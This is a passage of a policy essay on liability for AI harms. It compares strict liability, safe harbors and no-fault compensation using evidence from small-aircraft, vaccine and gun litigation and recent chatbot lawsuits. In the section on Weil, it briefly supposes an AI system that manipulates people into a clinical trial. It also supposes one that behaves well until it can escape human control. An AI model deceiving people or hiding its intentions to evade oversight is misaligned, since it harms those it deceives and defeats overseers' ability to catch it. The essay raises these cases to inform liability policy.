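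Compulsory insurance might lead the poorer developer to spend $50 million on safety. If it had to carry $2 billion of coverage, and the insurer could see its safety program and charge accordingly, it would face the same costs as a developer able to pay in full and would make the same choice. It wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily, since three quarters of the premium would cover losses that it could otherwise leave to its victims. But Shavell warns that the requirement makes developers less careful if insurers can't observe their precautions. The premium is then the same however careful the developer is, and the developer, now fully covered, has even less reason to prevent accidents. Shavell also considers direct safety regulation, minimum asset requirements and criminal penalties, and finds drawbacks in each.

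### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that everybody knows what the law requires. In practice, a developer doesn't know exactly how much care a jury will expect, and Shavell shows that this uncertainty can push firms to spend more than the law requires, to protect themselves against a jury's mistake. A safe harbor with clear conditions removes that reason to spend more. This saves money if the extra precautions were wasteful, but it makes the public less safe if the conditions are too weak.

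The example also assumes that victims can prove who hurt them. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If a criminal could have used any of five similar chatbots, each developer may escape liability. Suppose victims can trace only one disaster in four to the developer. Even the rich developer then expects to pay an average of $500 million for a $2 billion disaster, and it spends nothing on safety. In principle, courts could correct this by quadrupling damages when a disaster is traced, but the developer would need $8 billion to pay them.

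Some precautions, such as taking an odd test result seriously, are hard for outsiders to see. Under strict liability, a developer has a reason to take them anyway, because it pays for whatever goes wrong. A safe harbor can only reward precautions that a statute describes and someone can check.

Developers also decide whether to release a product at all. An agent might earn $60 million before safety costs and bring no other benefits. If it would still cause $20 million of expected harm with the $50 million program, society would be better off without it. A strictly liable developer would face costs of $72 million and keep it off the market. A developer in a safe harbor set at $50 million would face costs of $52 million and release it.

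Competition can change the results too. As van der Merwe and colleagues note, one company's carelessness can weaken its rivals' reasons to be careful. Suppose the $50 million program also delayed the release and cost the rich developer $15 million in sales. Under full liability, that program would now cost $87 million in total, so the developer would switch to the $20 million program, which would cost $86 million. A safe harbor conditioned on the $50 million program would reverse that choice, because with immunity the better program would cost only $67 million. A conditional safe harbor can therefore improve the precautions of even a developer that could pay for all the harm, if competition has already weakened them.

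Finally, a regulator could require the $50 million program without offering immunity in return. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) argues that regulators lack knowledge about risk, so their rules won't reduce it by the right amount. The drafter of a safe harbor has the same problem. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm, and the developer works out which precautions are worth taking.

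### Weil's case for strict liability and near-miss damages

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil builds on that advantage to argue that courts should treat the creation of powerful, poorly understood AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, subject to strict liability.

Weil objects to negligence mainly because courts ask too narrow a question. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a developer that carries out the usual tests and safety training will probably escape liability if someone then gets around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. The usual precautions may not be good enough, and the responsible choice may be to wait. The same objection applies to safe harbors based on current best practice.

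But strict liability does nothing about harms that a company can't pay for, so Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. In Weil's example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for those injuries and for the much larger risk it took by using a system that deceives people.

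Charging for near misses can give even the developer with $500 million the same incentive as full liability. Suppose there are ten near misses for every disaster, and safety spending reduces both in the same proportion. If a court charges $200 million for each near miss, the developer's expected bill is the same as under full liability for the $2 billion disaster, so it chooses the $50 million program. If there are only two near misses per disaster, the court would have to charge $1 billion for each, which is more than the developer has.

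Weil acknowledges this limit. With 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with ten they probably couldn't deter the most extreme risks. Warning shots may be rarest for the most dangerous systems, because an AI system that understood its situation might behave well until it could escape human control. If warning shots turn out to be rare, Weil thinks governments may need to approve AI models before release, as they approve drugs.

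Courts would also have to put a price on a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil wants safety researchers to develop methods for this, but a large error in either direction would distort the developer's choice. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that heavy reliance on tort law is premature, because judges without technical knowledge could shape a technology that nobody fully understands yet. It also warns that small developers could struggle to follow different rules in every state, and cites as one example a Rhode Island bill, S0358, that comes close to strict liability. Under the bill, developers would pay when their AI injured someone other than a user, if a human who did the same thing would have been negligent or acted intentionally. Taking care would not necessarily protect the developer.

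Weil responds to the objection that strict liability would slow innovation by arguing that it would do so only when the expected harm approaches the benefits in size, which is when society should want caution. This argument is weaker for products whose benefits go largely to people who never pay the developer. Weil concedes that strict liability has other limits: companies might move to countries with weaker laws, no individual could sue over harms such as election interference, and racing between developers could still distort their decisions.

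### What happened when Congress limited suits over small aircraft

These predictions are hard to test because makers and users often change their behavior at the same time. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 made it possible to study users separately. It ended product liability suits against manufacturers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was more than 18 years old. The law immediately ended this liability for about two thirds of the American small-aircraft fleet. The manufacturers had designed those planes long before, so any sudden change in accidents had to come mainly from owners and pilots.

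Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used aircraft registrations and accident records from 1982 to 2003 for a sample of 20,000 planes (367,176 yearly observations). They compared planes on either side of the age limit before and after the law. Their main estimate was that losing the right to sue reduced a plane's chance of an accident by about 11 percent. The result was almost the same for planes that turned 18 after the law passed. They found no such drop when they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987.

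Pilots and owners seem to have become more careful because they bore more of the cost of a crash. They retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night. To measure other precautions, the researchers looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since those planes should resemble the fleet as a whole. After the law, crews in these accidents were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed flight plans, and their planes were more likely to have been inspected recently.

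The evidence on serious crashes is less clear. The 2008 paper estimated that the law prevented about 58 deaths a year. That estimate assumed that deaths fell in line with accidents, but the paper found a decline only in minor accidents. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok reported that the published version put the overall decline at 13.6 percent and also found fewer major accidents, at least among those without a mechanical failure.

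These results support the idea that people take more care when they bear the loss. They don't show that a shielded manufacturer designs safe products, because the designs were already fixed. Helland and Tabarrok also caution that aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have plenty of safety information, so users of other products may not respond the same way. A radiologist who can't sue an AI developer might check each scan more carefully, but a pedestrian can't check the faulty AI calculations an engineer used to design a footbridge.

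Liability can also affect safety by changing which products people use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. They concluded that this increase cut sales of new planes by 90 percent and left pilots flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The simple calculation misses this effect because it covers only one product, not the older or cheaper one a customer might use instead.

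### Shielding products that a regulator has approved

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires clinical trials before it approves a drug. In *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010) argue that if the agency's minimum safety standard is higher than what liability alone would produce, lawsuits make the drug more expensive without making it safer.

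The AI example gives the same result. If a regulator requires the $50 million program, the rich developer spends $50 million on safety with or without immunity, and immunity lowers its expected costs from $72 million to $52 million. If the regulator requires only the $20 million program, immunity reduces safety spending from $50 million to $20 million. The effect on safety therefore depends on whether the regulator's minimum is stricter than the standard liability would create. For drugs, Philipson and colleagues think it usually is, partly because companies seldom run more trials than the FDA demands.

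Their only data come from the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. To isolate the cost of lawsuits, they compared two vaccines that differed in one component. The DTP vaccine protected against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), and its pertussis component had attracted many suits. The DT vaccine left that component out. After the program began in 1988, the inflation-adjusted, pre-tax price of DTP fell by 34 percent, while the price of DT rose slightly. This is good evidence that the shield lowered costs.

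The safety evidence is weaker. The researchers counted reports of health problems after vaccination from 1990 to 2006. Vaccines introduced before the program averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses and later ones averaged 9.28, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody had checked whether the vaccines caused the reported problems, and the researchers estimated doses from the number of children of the recommended age. They also compared vaccines for different diseases, so the newer ones might have been even safer without the shield.

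Philipson and colleagues accept that immunity could reduce safety where lawsuits make up for poor enforcement by the regulator. This problem is greater for frontier AI because no American agency has to approve a new model before its release. In their argument about price, they also assume that the people at risk are the buyers, who learn about the danger from the FDA and can decide whether the drug is worth it. Buyers have little reason to consider the harm a product does to strangers. Even if a regulator required every worthwhile precaution, immunity would keep the remaining harm out of the price, and people would use risky AI more than they should.

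## Checking whether lawsuits threaten supply: vaccines, guns and AI

Legislators who propose a liability shield usually warn that lawsuits will drive producers out of the market or stop them from inventing anything new. Congress heard this warning about vaccines in the 1980s and guns in the early 2000s, and is hearing it now about AI.

If lawsuits threaten supply, we would expect companies to leave the market, prices to rise much faster than production costs, insurers to refuse coverage, and finished or nearly finished products to go unreleased. All of these also happen for other reasons. For example, a company that loses money to a stronger competitor may blame its legal bills when it quits. The best evidence therefore comes from comparing a product that attracts lawsuits with a similar one that doesn't, or from following the same product after the lawsuits stop. A withdrawal isn't always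 a loss to the public, because liability is supposed to keep a product off the market when it does more harm than good.

### The whooping-cough vaccine

Vaccine makers had reason to worry about liability before the suits over DTP, the combined whooping-cough vaccine. Normally, a company that made a vaccine properly and warned of its side effects was not liable for them. In 1974, however, a federal appeals court upheld an award to the family of a girl who developed polio after receiving oral polio vaccine at a county clinic in Texas. The package insert described the risk, but nobody at the clinic told her parents, and the court held that the manufacturer should have made sure they were warned. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) said that a lawyer could conclude from this ruling and a similar one in 1977 that manufacturers would be held liable no matter what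 they did.

In 1976, the federal government planned to vaccinate nearly everyone against swine flu, but the manufacturers couldn't get insurance at a price they would accept. They refused to carry the risk themselves, partly because there was so little time for safety testing. The program went ahead only after Congress made the government the defendant in place of the manufacturers. More than 45 million people received the vaccine, and a small number developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By the time of the council's report, the government had paid claimants more than $73 million. That was less than $2 per person vaccinated, but it would have been a large expense for the manufacturers because the government expected to buy the vaccine at close to cost.

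The alarm over DTP began in Britain. According to the medical review *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 1974 study described 36 children who had severe neurological problems after vaccination. Official advisers concluded that the risk was extremely low, but vaccination rates fell and whooping cough epidemics followed. In 1982, the NBC documentary *DPT: Vaccine Roulette* spread the same fear among American parents.

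American lawsuits multiplied soon afterward. *DTP Vaccine Legislation*, a law review article, counts 140 suits against the three manufacturers from 1978 to 1984, more than half of them in 1984 alone. The families who named a sum that year asked for $46.5 million on average, up from $10.8 million in 1980, according to Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*

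Two of the three manufacturers, Wyeth and Connaught, then pulled back. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that they were still making DTP to fill existing government and hospital contracts, but only Lederle was selling it through normal channels. Two of Lederle's batches then failed the company's own quality checks at a time of peak demand. At a congressional hearing, Representative Henry Waxman asked Lederle's president why a dose that cost the company 20 cents to make sold for $2.80.

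| Year | Suits filed over DTP | Manufacturers | Price per dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4 | — | $0.12 |
| 1984 | 73 | Three, but only Lederle selling through normal channels | $2.80 (Lederle) |
| 1986 | 255 | Two | $11.40 (Lederle) |
| 1989 | 50 | — | — |
| 1990 | Perhaps under 25 by late November | Lederle and Connaught still selling | $5.41 (Lederle), plus $4.56 tax |

The 1980 price comes from a congressman's press release, which Medtech Insight reported, and the later prices come from Lederle. The table therefore shows the direction of prices more reliably than the exact size of the increase.

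The drop in price after 1986 is the strongest sign that lawsuits had driven it up. The compensation program opened in 1988. According to Pink Sheet, Lederle was still adding $2.62 to each dose early that year to cover its legal risk. By November 1990, Lederle had cut its price four times, and its president told a federal advisory commission that every cut reflected the decline in lawsuits and the existence of the program. Pink Sheet reported that about 80 percent of people with pending DTP suits had chosen to file with the program. Even with the new tax, a dose cost 13 percent less than in 1986. Connaught had cut its price by 59 percent since 1987 and gave the same reason.

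Both companies wanted the program to continue, so they had a motive to praise it. But they did cut their prices, and Lederle warned that the old liability would return if the program faltered.

Prices alone can mislead, though. The price of Merck's measles, mumps and rubella vaccine rose from $15.15 in 1986 to $24.11 in 1990, even though the same law shielded that vaccine and Merck reported that the legal climate had improved. Merck's lawyer said the company had never added a specific charge for liability, so it had none to remove.

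The economist Richard Manning dealt with this problem in 1994 by comparing DTP with DT, the vaccines that Philipson and colleagues later used. DTP's whooping-cough component adds almost nothing to the cost of production, so it can't explain a large gap in price. According to Philipson and colleagues, Manning found that liability accounted for up to 90 percent of the price of DTP. This is an upper limit because, if some companies stopped selling DTP but kept selling DT, less competition could also have raised DTP's price.

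It is harder to say how many companies left because of lawsuits. Kim and colleagues note that by 1986 the country also had just one manufacturer of polio vaccine and one of measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. They list litigation, rising production costs and a small market as reasons for exits. Danzon and Pereira found that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality contributed to exits from American vaccine markets. A market like this may support only one or two producers even if nobody sues. That makes lawsuits more dangerous to supply, because the loss of one more producer can cause a shortage.

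Later research undercut the most serious claims in the DTP suits. Families had blamed the vaccine for encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function that left some children severely disabled. *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)*, a medical reference chapter, explains that researchers have since identified Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy caused by a genetic mutation. In children with the mutation, fever after vaccination probably triggered the first seizures of a disease they already had. Still, about half the children who received the vaccine had minor reactions such as swelling or fever, five times the rate for DT, and about 6 in 10,000 had a seizure with fever, which did no lasting harm.

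Lawsuits over injuries that a product didn't cause can threaten supply without making the product safer, since more care by the manufacturer wouldn't have prevented those injuries. Juries in the 1980s had to decide causation before the genetic evidence existed. Some also heard arguments that went beyond any one company's conduct. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) complained that two verdicts from 1984 rested on the theory that American vaccine policy should have been different.

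### New vaccines after the shield

Protecting the supply of an existing vaccine is different from encouraging companies to develop better ones. The main evidence on development comes from Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, which examines three policies that made certain vaccines more profitable: the 1986 shield, a 1991 federal recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu shots.

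Together, the policies affected vaccines against six diseases or groups of diseases. Finkelstein counted new clinical trials for these and for 26 unaffected diseases each year from 1983 to 1999, then compared the changes. Before 1987, each affected disease had averaged about 0.5 new trials a year. The policies were associated with an extra 1.2 to 1.3 a year. General progress in vaccine science does not seem to explain this growth, because it should have increased trials about equally in both groups. Approvals of new vaccines also rose, but only after a policy had been in place for at least seven years, about the time a vaccine takes to get from its first trial to approval. Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patent applications, so the money seems to have gone mainly into the last stage of development.

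This result is often useful to supporters of a shield, but it averages three policies, only one of which limited liability. The trial counts for the shielded vaccines differ widely. Between 1983–1986 and 1996–1999, the number of new trials rose from 0.5 to 2.25 a year for whooping cough and from 0.25 to 2.75 for diphtheria and tetanus. It barely rose for polio and didn't rise for measles, mumps and rubella. The increases for whooping cough and for diphtheria and tetanus also overlap, because Finkelstein counted a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease category it covered.

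Kim and colleagues estimated the shield's effects separately from those of Medicare's decisions to cover hepatitis B and flu vaccines. They estimated that the shield raised production by about 4 million doses a year for each type of vaccine, while Medicare coverage raised it by as much as 20 million. Only Medicare coverage clearly increased the number of trials. The shield's estimated effects on trials and prices were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data run from 1980 to 1995, so they miss some of the later trials that Finkelstein counted. Still, a government that wants new products may get more from promising to buy them than from limiting lawsuits.

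Finkelstein also doubts that most of the research the shield encouraged was worth its cost, because very good vaccines already existed for three of the four shielded categories. A company that develops a similar vaccine mostly takes customers from its rivals. But this waste was small compared with the benefit of keeping children vaccinated, so even a slight improvement in supply would have outweighed it.

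### The cities' suits against gun makers

New Orleans sued the gun industry in October 1998, about two weeks before Chicago did. New Orleans argued that guns were defective because they lacked devices to stop children, thieves and other unauthorized people from firing them. Chicago, which banned handguns at the time, accused the industry of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. It argued that manufacturers kept supplying suburban stores with guns they knew would end up illegally in the city. About thirty cities and counties eventually sued, many on one or both of these theories.

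Most of the suits had failed by the time Congress passed PLCAA in 2005. Louisiana's legislature barred the New Orleans suit, and the state's supreme court upheld that law in 2001. Connecticut's supreme court ruled that year that Bridgeport's losses were too indirect to support a suit. Boston dropped its case in 2002, and Cincinnati dropped its own in 2003 after winning the right to pursue it. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's claims in November 2004. A few suits survived, including one by Gary, Indiana, but no city had won a verdict against a manufacturer.

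The industry therefore argued that it could win every case and still go bankrupt from paying its lawyers. PLCAA's supporters in Congress put the defense costs at more than $200 million. That is a lot for small companies with little insurance, and a city with many similar claims could wear them down. But Sturm, Ruger, one of the largest manufacturers, told its investors in those years that litigation was unlikely to materially affect its financial position, although it might hurt the results of a particular period. Such filings deserve more weight than a warning to Congress because a company has legal reasons to be accurate in them, but these are evidence about only one well-funded company.

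One gun maker, Bryco Arms, did file for bankruptcy after a verdict. In 2003, a California jury held the company and its owner liable for about $24 million after a boy was shot and paralyzed when one of its pistols accidentally fired while someone was trying to unload it. That case concerned an accident and an alleged design defect, while the cities were suing mainly over crime.

On March 17, 2000, Smith & Wesson tried to settle lawsuits against it by signing an agreement with the Clinton administration and several local governments. The company promised to put locks on its guns, spend 2 percent of its revenue on developing guns that only an authorized user could fire, and require its dealers to follow stricter sales rules. In return, the governments that signed would drop their suits or refrain from suing.

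Gun owners and dealers responded by boycotting Smith & Wesson, and the National Rifle Association accused it of surrendering. Sales fell sharply, and the company laid off workers. Its British owner, Tomkins, had bought it for about $112 million in 1987 and sold it in May 2001 for $15 million plus the assumption of debt. The Bush administration did not enforce the agreement, and no other major manufacturer signed it.

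The lawsuits had pushed a company to accept safety measures it hadn't adopted on its own, but its customers then punished it for agreeing. A single company in that position has a strong reason to keep fighting in court. A rule that bound every manufacturer would have left gun owners with fewer alternatives.

### Would liability stop AI development?

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a February 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, that lawsuits could threaten the supply of AI. He notes that the law has limited liability for many innovative products, including COVID-19 vaccines, commercial rockets and internet platforms. Software companies have had similar protection without a statute, because their contracts disclaim responsibility and courts have struggled to define reasonable care in programming. Ball thinks this freedom helped software drive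 American growth, and that tort liability could bring it "to a dramatic halt."

He also thinks the danger could arise without a new law. Judges and juries built most of modern product liability law, so they could extend it to AI even if the industry defeated every state bill. The more work people delegate to AI, the more often its mistakes will hurt someone who never agreed to a software contract.

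Ball doubts that AI should keep software's protection from liability, and he proposes several compromises instead of simply giving developers immunity. In one, developers who follow industry best practices would be safe from lawsuits, while a startup with a different approach could ignore those practices and rely on insurance. He accepts that liability does little to make managers prepare for catastrophes.

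His examples show that shielded industries can innovate, but not that the shields were the reason. Makers of cars, medical devices and prescription drugs also introduced many new products while facing lawsuits. COVID-19 vaccine makers had huge government orders as well as a shield.

Investors have not behaved as if liability were about to halt AI. OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment in February 2026, when several families were already suing it over deaths they blamed on ChatGPT. This is weak evidence about smaller companies, which can't absorb years of legal fees as easily. It also doesn't show how much more investors would have spent under a liability shield, or which products they would have funded.

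Insurers have been more cautious. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability coverage from January 2026. An insurer that adopts them can decline to pay when a business's use of AI injures someone. This only partly resembles 1976, when vaccine makers refused to supply swine flu vaccine without liability protection, because AI developers have continued to release models. But a hospital or small business without coverage might decide not to use those models, so an insurance problem could affect customers first.

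### What the chatbot suits have changed

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, is the clearest case of a company withdrawing an AI service under legal pressure. On October 22, 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son. The same day, the company announced new protections for minors, including a prompt that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. Two Texas families sued that December, and within days Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about defects in its design.

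Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by November 25. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

OpenAI also changed its product after being sued. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued on August 26, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. That day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it would introduce parental controls, which it released on September 29. Seven more suits followed in November, some over deaths and others over severe psychological harm.

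State attorneys general also began bringing cases in 2026. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January, accusing it of endangering children and violating consumer protection law. These suits differ from the families' suits because a state can seek penalties and court orders even if no injured person sues. A shield that blocked only private tort claims might not stop them.

Judging by the timing, the suits probably influenced at least the announcements. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But a company may already have been working on a feature that it announces after a lawsuit, and Character.AI said in October 2024 that it had been investing in safety for the previous six months.

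Several other pressures preceded Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI, OpenAI and other chatbot companies in September 2025. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and the day before Character.AI announced the ban, senators introduced a bill to keep minors off such chatbots. The company itself cited news reports and questions from regulators. Meta also changed how its chatbots talked to teenagers in August 2025, after a news report on its internal rules prompted a Senate inquiry, so publicity and politics can have some effect without a lawsuit like Garcia's.

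But the suits added to those other pressures. The complaints made long extracts from private conversations public, and parents who had sued testified before the Senate in September 2025. All of these changes came before any jury had found a chatbot company liable for a death. A shield that ended cases at the first filing would have removed the prospect of discovery, a trial and a large payment, though the complaints would still have been public.

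Ball's supporters could say that liability helped take a useful product off the market when open-ended chats for teenagers ended, while Garcia's supporters could say that a company finally withdrew a dangerous one. Which description is right depends on how many teenagers the chats harmed and how many they helped, and the withdrawal doesn't show either number.

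## Paying the injured without a lawsuit: how the vaccine fund works

When Congress barred most lawsuits against vaccine makers, it let injured people seek compensation from a public fund instead. The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has received about 30,000 claims since 1988, enough to judge what a no-fault fund does well and poorly, and how much of it could apply to AI.

### From injury to payment

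Suppose a teacher gets a flu shot on October 1, and two weeks later her legs weaken. Doctors diagnose Guillain-Barré syndrome, the nerve disorder that some people developed after the 1976 swine flu vaccinations. She spends a month in the hospital and misses a year of work.

Before she can sue the company that made the vaccine or the pharmacist who gave it to her for more than $1,000, she must file a petition with the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. She has three years from her first symptom to file it. Her injury must also be serious, which usually means its effects lasted more than six months. Her opponent is the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the manufacturer takes no part. Justice Department lawyers represent the Secretary, and the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the agency that runs the program, reviews her medical records.

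A special master, a court officer who works much like a judge, decides the case without a jury. The court's judges appoint special masters for four-year terms, and the law allows only eight at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). A special master can hold a hearing or decide from the written record.

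The teacher has to connect the vaccine to her illness, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. She may be able to make that connection using the Vaccine Injury Table, a federal regulation that lists the 16 vaccines the program covers, the injuries associated with each one, and how soon after the shot each injury should appear. For flu vaccine, it lists Guillain-Barré syndrome that begins 3 to 42 days later. Her weakness began on day 14, so the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. The government can defeat the presumption by proving that something else was the more likely cause, such as a bacterial infection known to trigger the syndrome.

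If her weakness had begun ten weeks after the shot, she would get no presumption. She would have to meet a test from *Althen*, a 2005 appeals court decision. It requires a medical theory of how the vaccine could cause the illness, a logical sequence of events suggesting that it did in her case, and a delay between shot and symptoms that fits the theory. The court did not require published research, so a petitioner can win while the science is unsettled. But she would probably need an expert witness, and the government could bring its own.

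The fund pays a claimant's lawyer whether the claimant wins or loses, as long as the claimant filed in good faith and had a reasonable basis for the claim. The lawyer can't charge the claimant anything more. This matters most for people with small or uncertain claims, because a lawyer working for a share of the winnings might turn them away.

If she accepts the judgment, she collects any award and gives up her right to sue over the same injury. If she rejects it, she loses any award but can sue the manufacturer. She can also withdraw her petition and sue if the special master hasn't decided within 240 days. In a brief cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the Justice Department said that 99.8 percent of successful claimants had accepted their awards.

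### Where the money comes from

A trust fund supported by a tax on vaccines pays the awards and the lawyers' fees. The tax is $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents (HRSA, 2025), so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. Congress pays separately for the special masters, the government's lawyers and the medical reviewers.

Two companies that make the same type of vaccine pay the same tax even if one is much more careful. The tax also isn't based on how often each vaccine leads to compensation. Flu and hepatitis A vaccines both carry a 75-cent tax. Yet among petitions filed from 2006 through 2024, the fund compensated about three people per million doses of flu vaccine and only about one per three million doses of hepatitis A vaccine, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026).

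Congress originally set different rates for different vaccines. The tax was $4.56 on a dose of DTP but only 6 cents on DT, which lacked the whooping-cough component. A company could lower its tax by selling a vaccine with a lower rate, but not by making DTP more carefully. Congress replaced these rates with the flat tax in 1997. Charging each company for its own record would be difficult because some injuries have nothing to do with the manufacturer. Many recent claims are for shoulder injuries caused by putting the needle in the wrong place.

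Manufacturers may not bear the tax at all. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in *Bruesewitz* that the price buyers pay includes it, so it costs manufacturers money only if it causes them to sell fewer doses. She saw no evidence that it did. Parents, insurers and government vaccination programs may be paying for most of the fund.

An injured person can recover medical and rehabilitation costs and lost earnings without an overall limit. Payments for pain and suffering are capped at $250,000, and the estate of someone killed by a vaccine receives a $250,000 death benefit. The program awards no punitive damages. Congress set both $250,000 figures in 1986 and has never raised them, although consumer prices have roughly tripled since. A drafter who wants a fund's payments to keep their value has to write an inflation adjustment into the law.

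### Which lawsuits survive

A petitioner who rejects the program's judgment enters an ordinary court with fewer claims than other injured consumers have:

| Claim against the manufacturer | Can it go ahead? | Effect of obeying federal drug rules |
|---|---|---|
| The company made this batch badly | Yes | Departing from the licensed method is evidence of a defect |
| The warnings were inadequate | Yes, but with a heavier burden | The court presumes that the warnings were proper |
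| The company failed to warn the patient directly | No, if that is the only complaint | None |
| The company should have designed a safer vaccine | No | None |
| The company should pay punitive damages | Only in limited cases | Rules them out unless there was fraud, wrongful withholding of information or other illegal activity |

The rule on direct warnings undid the 1974 polio decision that had alarmed manufacturers. Under the U.S. Code, a company can no longer lose a case solely because it failed to warn the patient or the patient's parents. It can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor.

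Compliance gives a manufacturer a defense only if it obeyed the rules that bear on the injury. The Supreme Court counted more than 90 federal regulations on how companies make drugs and vaccines, including rules on factory plumbing and ventilation, and noted that a company could lose its defense by materially violating one. Deceiving the regulator has a similar effect, but the injured person must still prove the rest of the case, including that the vaccine caused the injury.

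Under the act, states also can't prohibit the vaccine suits it leaves open, a limit that drafters of AI bills may overlook. Congress therefore set a minimum level of liability as well as a maximum. If an AI bill only preempts state laws that allow more lawsuits, states could still allow fewer.

### Why the Supreme Court barred design claims

Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she received a dose of the DTP vaccine in April 1992. She began having seizures within 24 hours and had more than 100 in the next month. Doctors diagnosed a lasting seizure disorder and developmental delay.

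Her parents filed a petition in April 1995, claiming that her injuries were on the table. A revision that took effect the month before had removed seizure disorders from the table for DTP, which made their case much harder. A special master rejected the petition in December 2002, more than seven years later, although the program paid $126,800 in legal fees and costs. The parents turned down the judgment and sued in 2005, arguing that the manufacturer should have used a safer design.

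The case depended on a sentence in the Vaccine Act that protects a manufacturer from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper directions and warnings. The Bruesewitzes argued that a side effect was avoidable if the company could have sold a safer vaccine. The manufacturer argued that the sentence did not let them challenge the vaccine's design.

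The court ruled for the manufacturer by six votes to two in February 2011. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that a company could always avoid a side effect by leaving the harmful ingredient out of the vaccine. If that counted as avoiding it, no side effect would be unavoidable and the protection would mean nothing. He concluded that "unavoidable" must refer to side effects of the vaccine as the company had designed it. He also noted that the sentence mentions manufacture and warnings but not design, the third kind of product defect.

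Scalia then considered how a jury would judge a vaccine's design. A safer vaccine may protect fewer children from disease, and the act doesn't specify how much protection to give up for safety, or whether the safer design must already have federal approval or could exist only in a laboratory. He thought Congress had left these judgments to the FDA and a federal vaccine program, which were supposed to promote safer vaccines. He also treated the tax as part of a bargain. He reasoned that manufacturers were unlikely to return to the market if they had to fund the program and still face the claims that were hardest to predict.

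Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result, but he thought the law's wording left the question close, so he relied more on its purpose and the views of federal health officials. Since nearly everyone who wins in the program accepts the award, he reasoned, most people who sue will be those the program turned down. Juries would then be second-guessing experts in the cases where juries and experts were most likely to disagree.

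Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have let the suit continue. She read the law as requiring a manufacturer to show that no feasible design would have prevented the injury without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. She objected that the majority had made 13 words of the sentence pointless, since Congress could have protected every properly made and labeled vaccine without mentioning unavoidable side effects. Scalia admitted that his reading made those words unnecessary but said hers did the same to other words.

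Sotomayor's argument about incentives is more useful to someone drafting an AI bill. No federal law required manufacturers to improve a vaccine as science advanced. The FDA decides whether the vaccine a company submits is safe and effective, not whether the company could have made a better one. Most childhood vaccines had only one or two manufacturers, so competition put little pressure on them. Removing the pressure of lawsuits too, she wrote, left a "regulatory vacuum". She also doubted that a ruling for the family would bring a flood of suits, because prescription drug makers had faced design claims for decades without shortages resulting.

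The majority never really answered the point about incentives. Scalia called Sotomayor's doubts about the federal agencies questionable but beside the point, because the court only had to decide what Congress had enacted. His reading also depended on the FDA's close supervision of vaccines. A drafter who copies the vaccine law's bar on design claims into an AI law without creating a similar regulator would leave a larger gap than the one Sotomayor described. The drafter would also be wise to state whether design claims survive, since the meaning of "unavoidable" took 25 years to settle.

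### What the fund has paid

By August 1, 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions, according to HRSA. The program had decided 26,670 of them, dismissing 13,360 and finding that 13,310 qualified for payment. It had paid out $5.67 billion, including $650 million for lawyers. That averages about $427,000 per award with all legal costs included, or about $378,000 counting only the money that went to the injured.

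These totals conceal a large change:

| Fiscal years | Claims decided | Share paid | Average payment to the injured |
|---|---|---|---|
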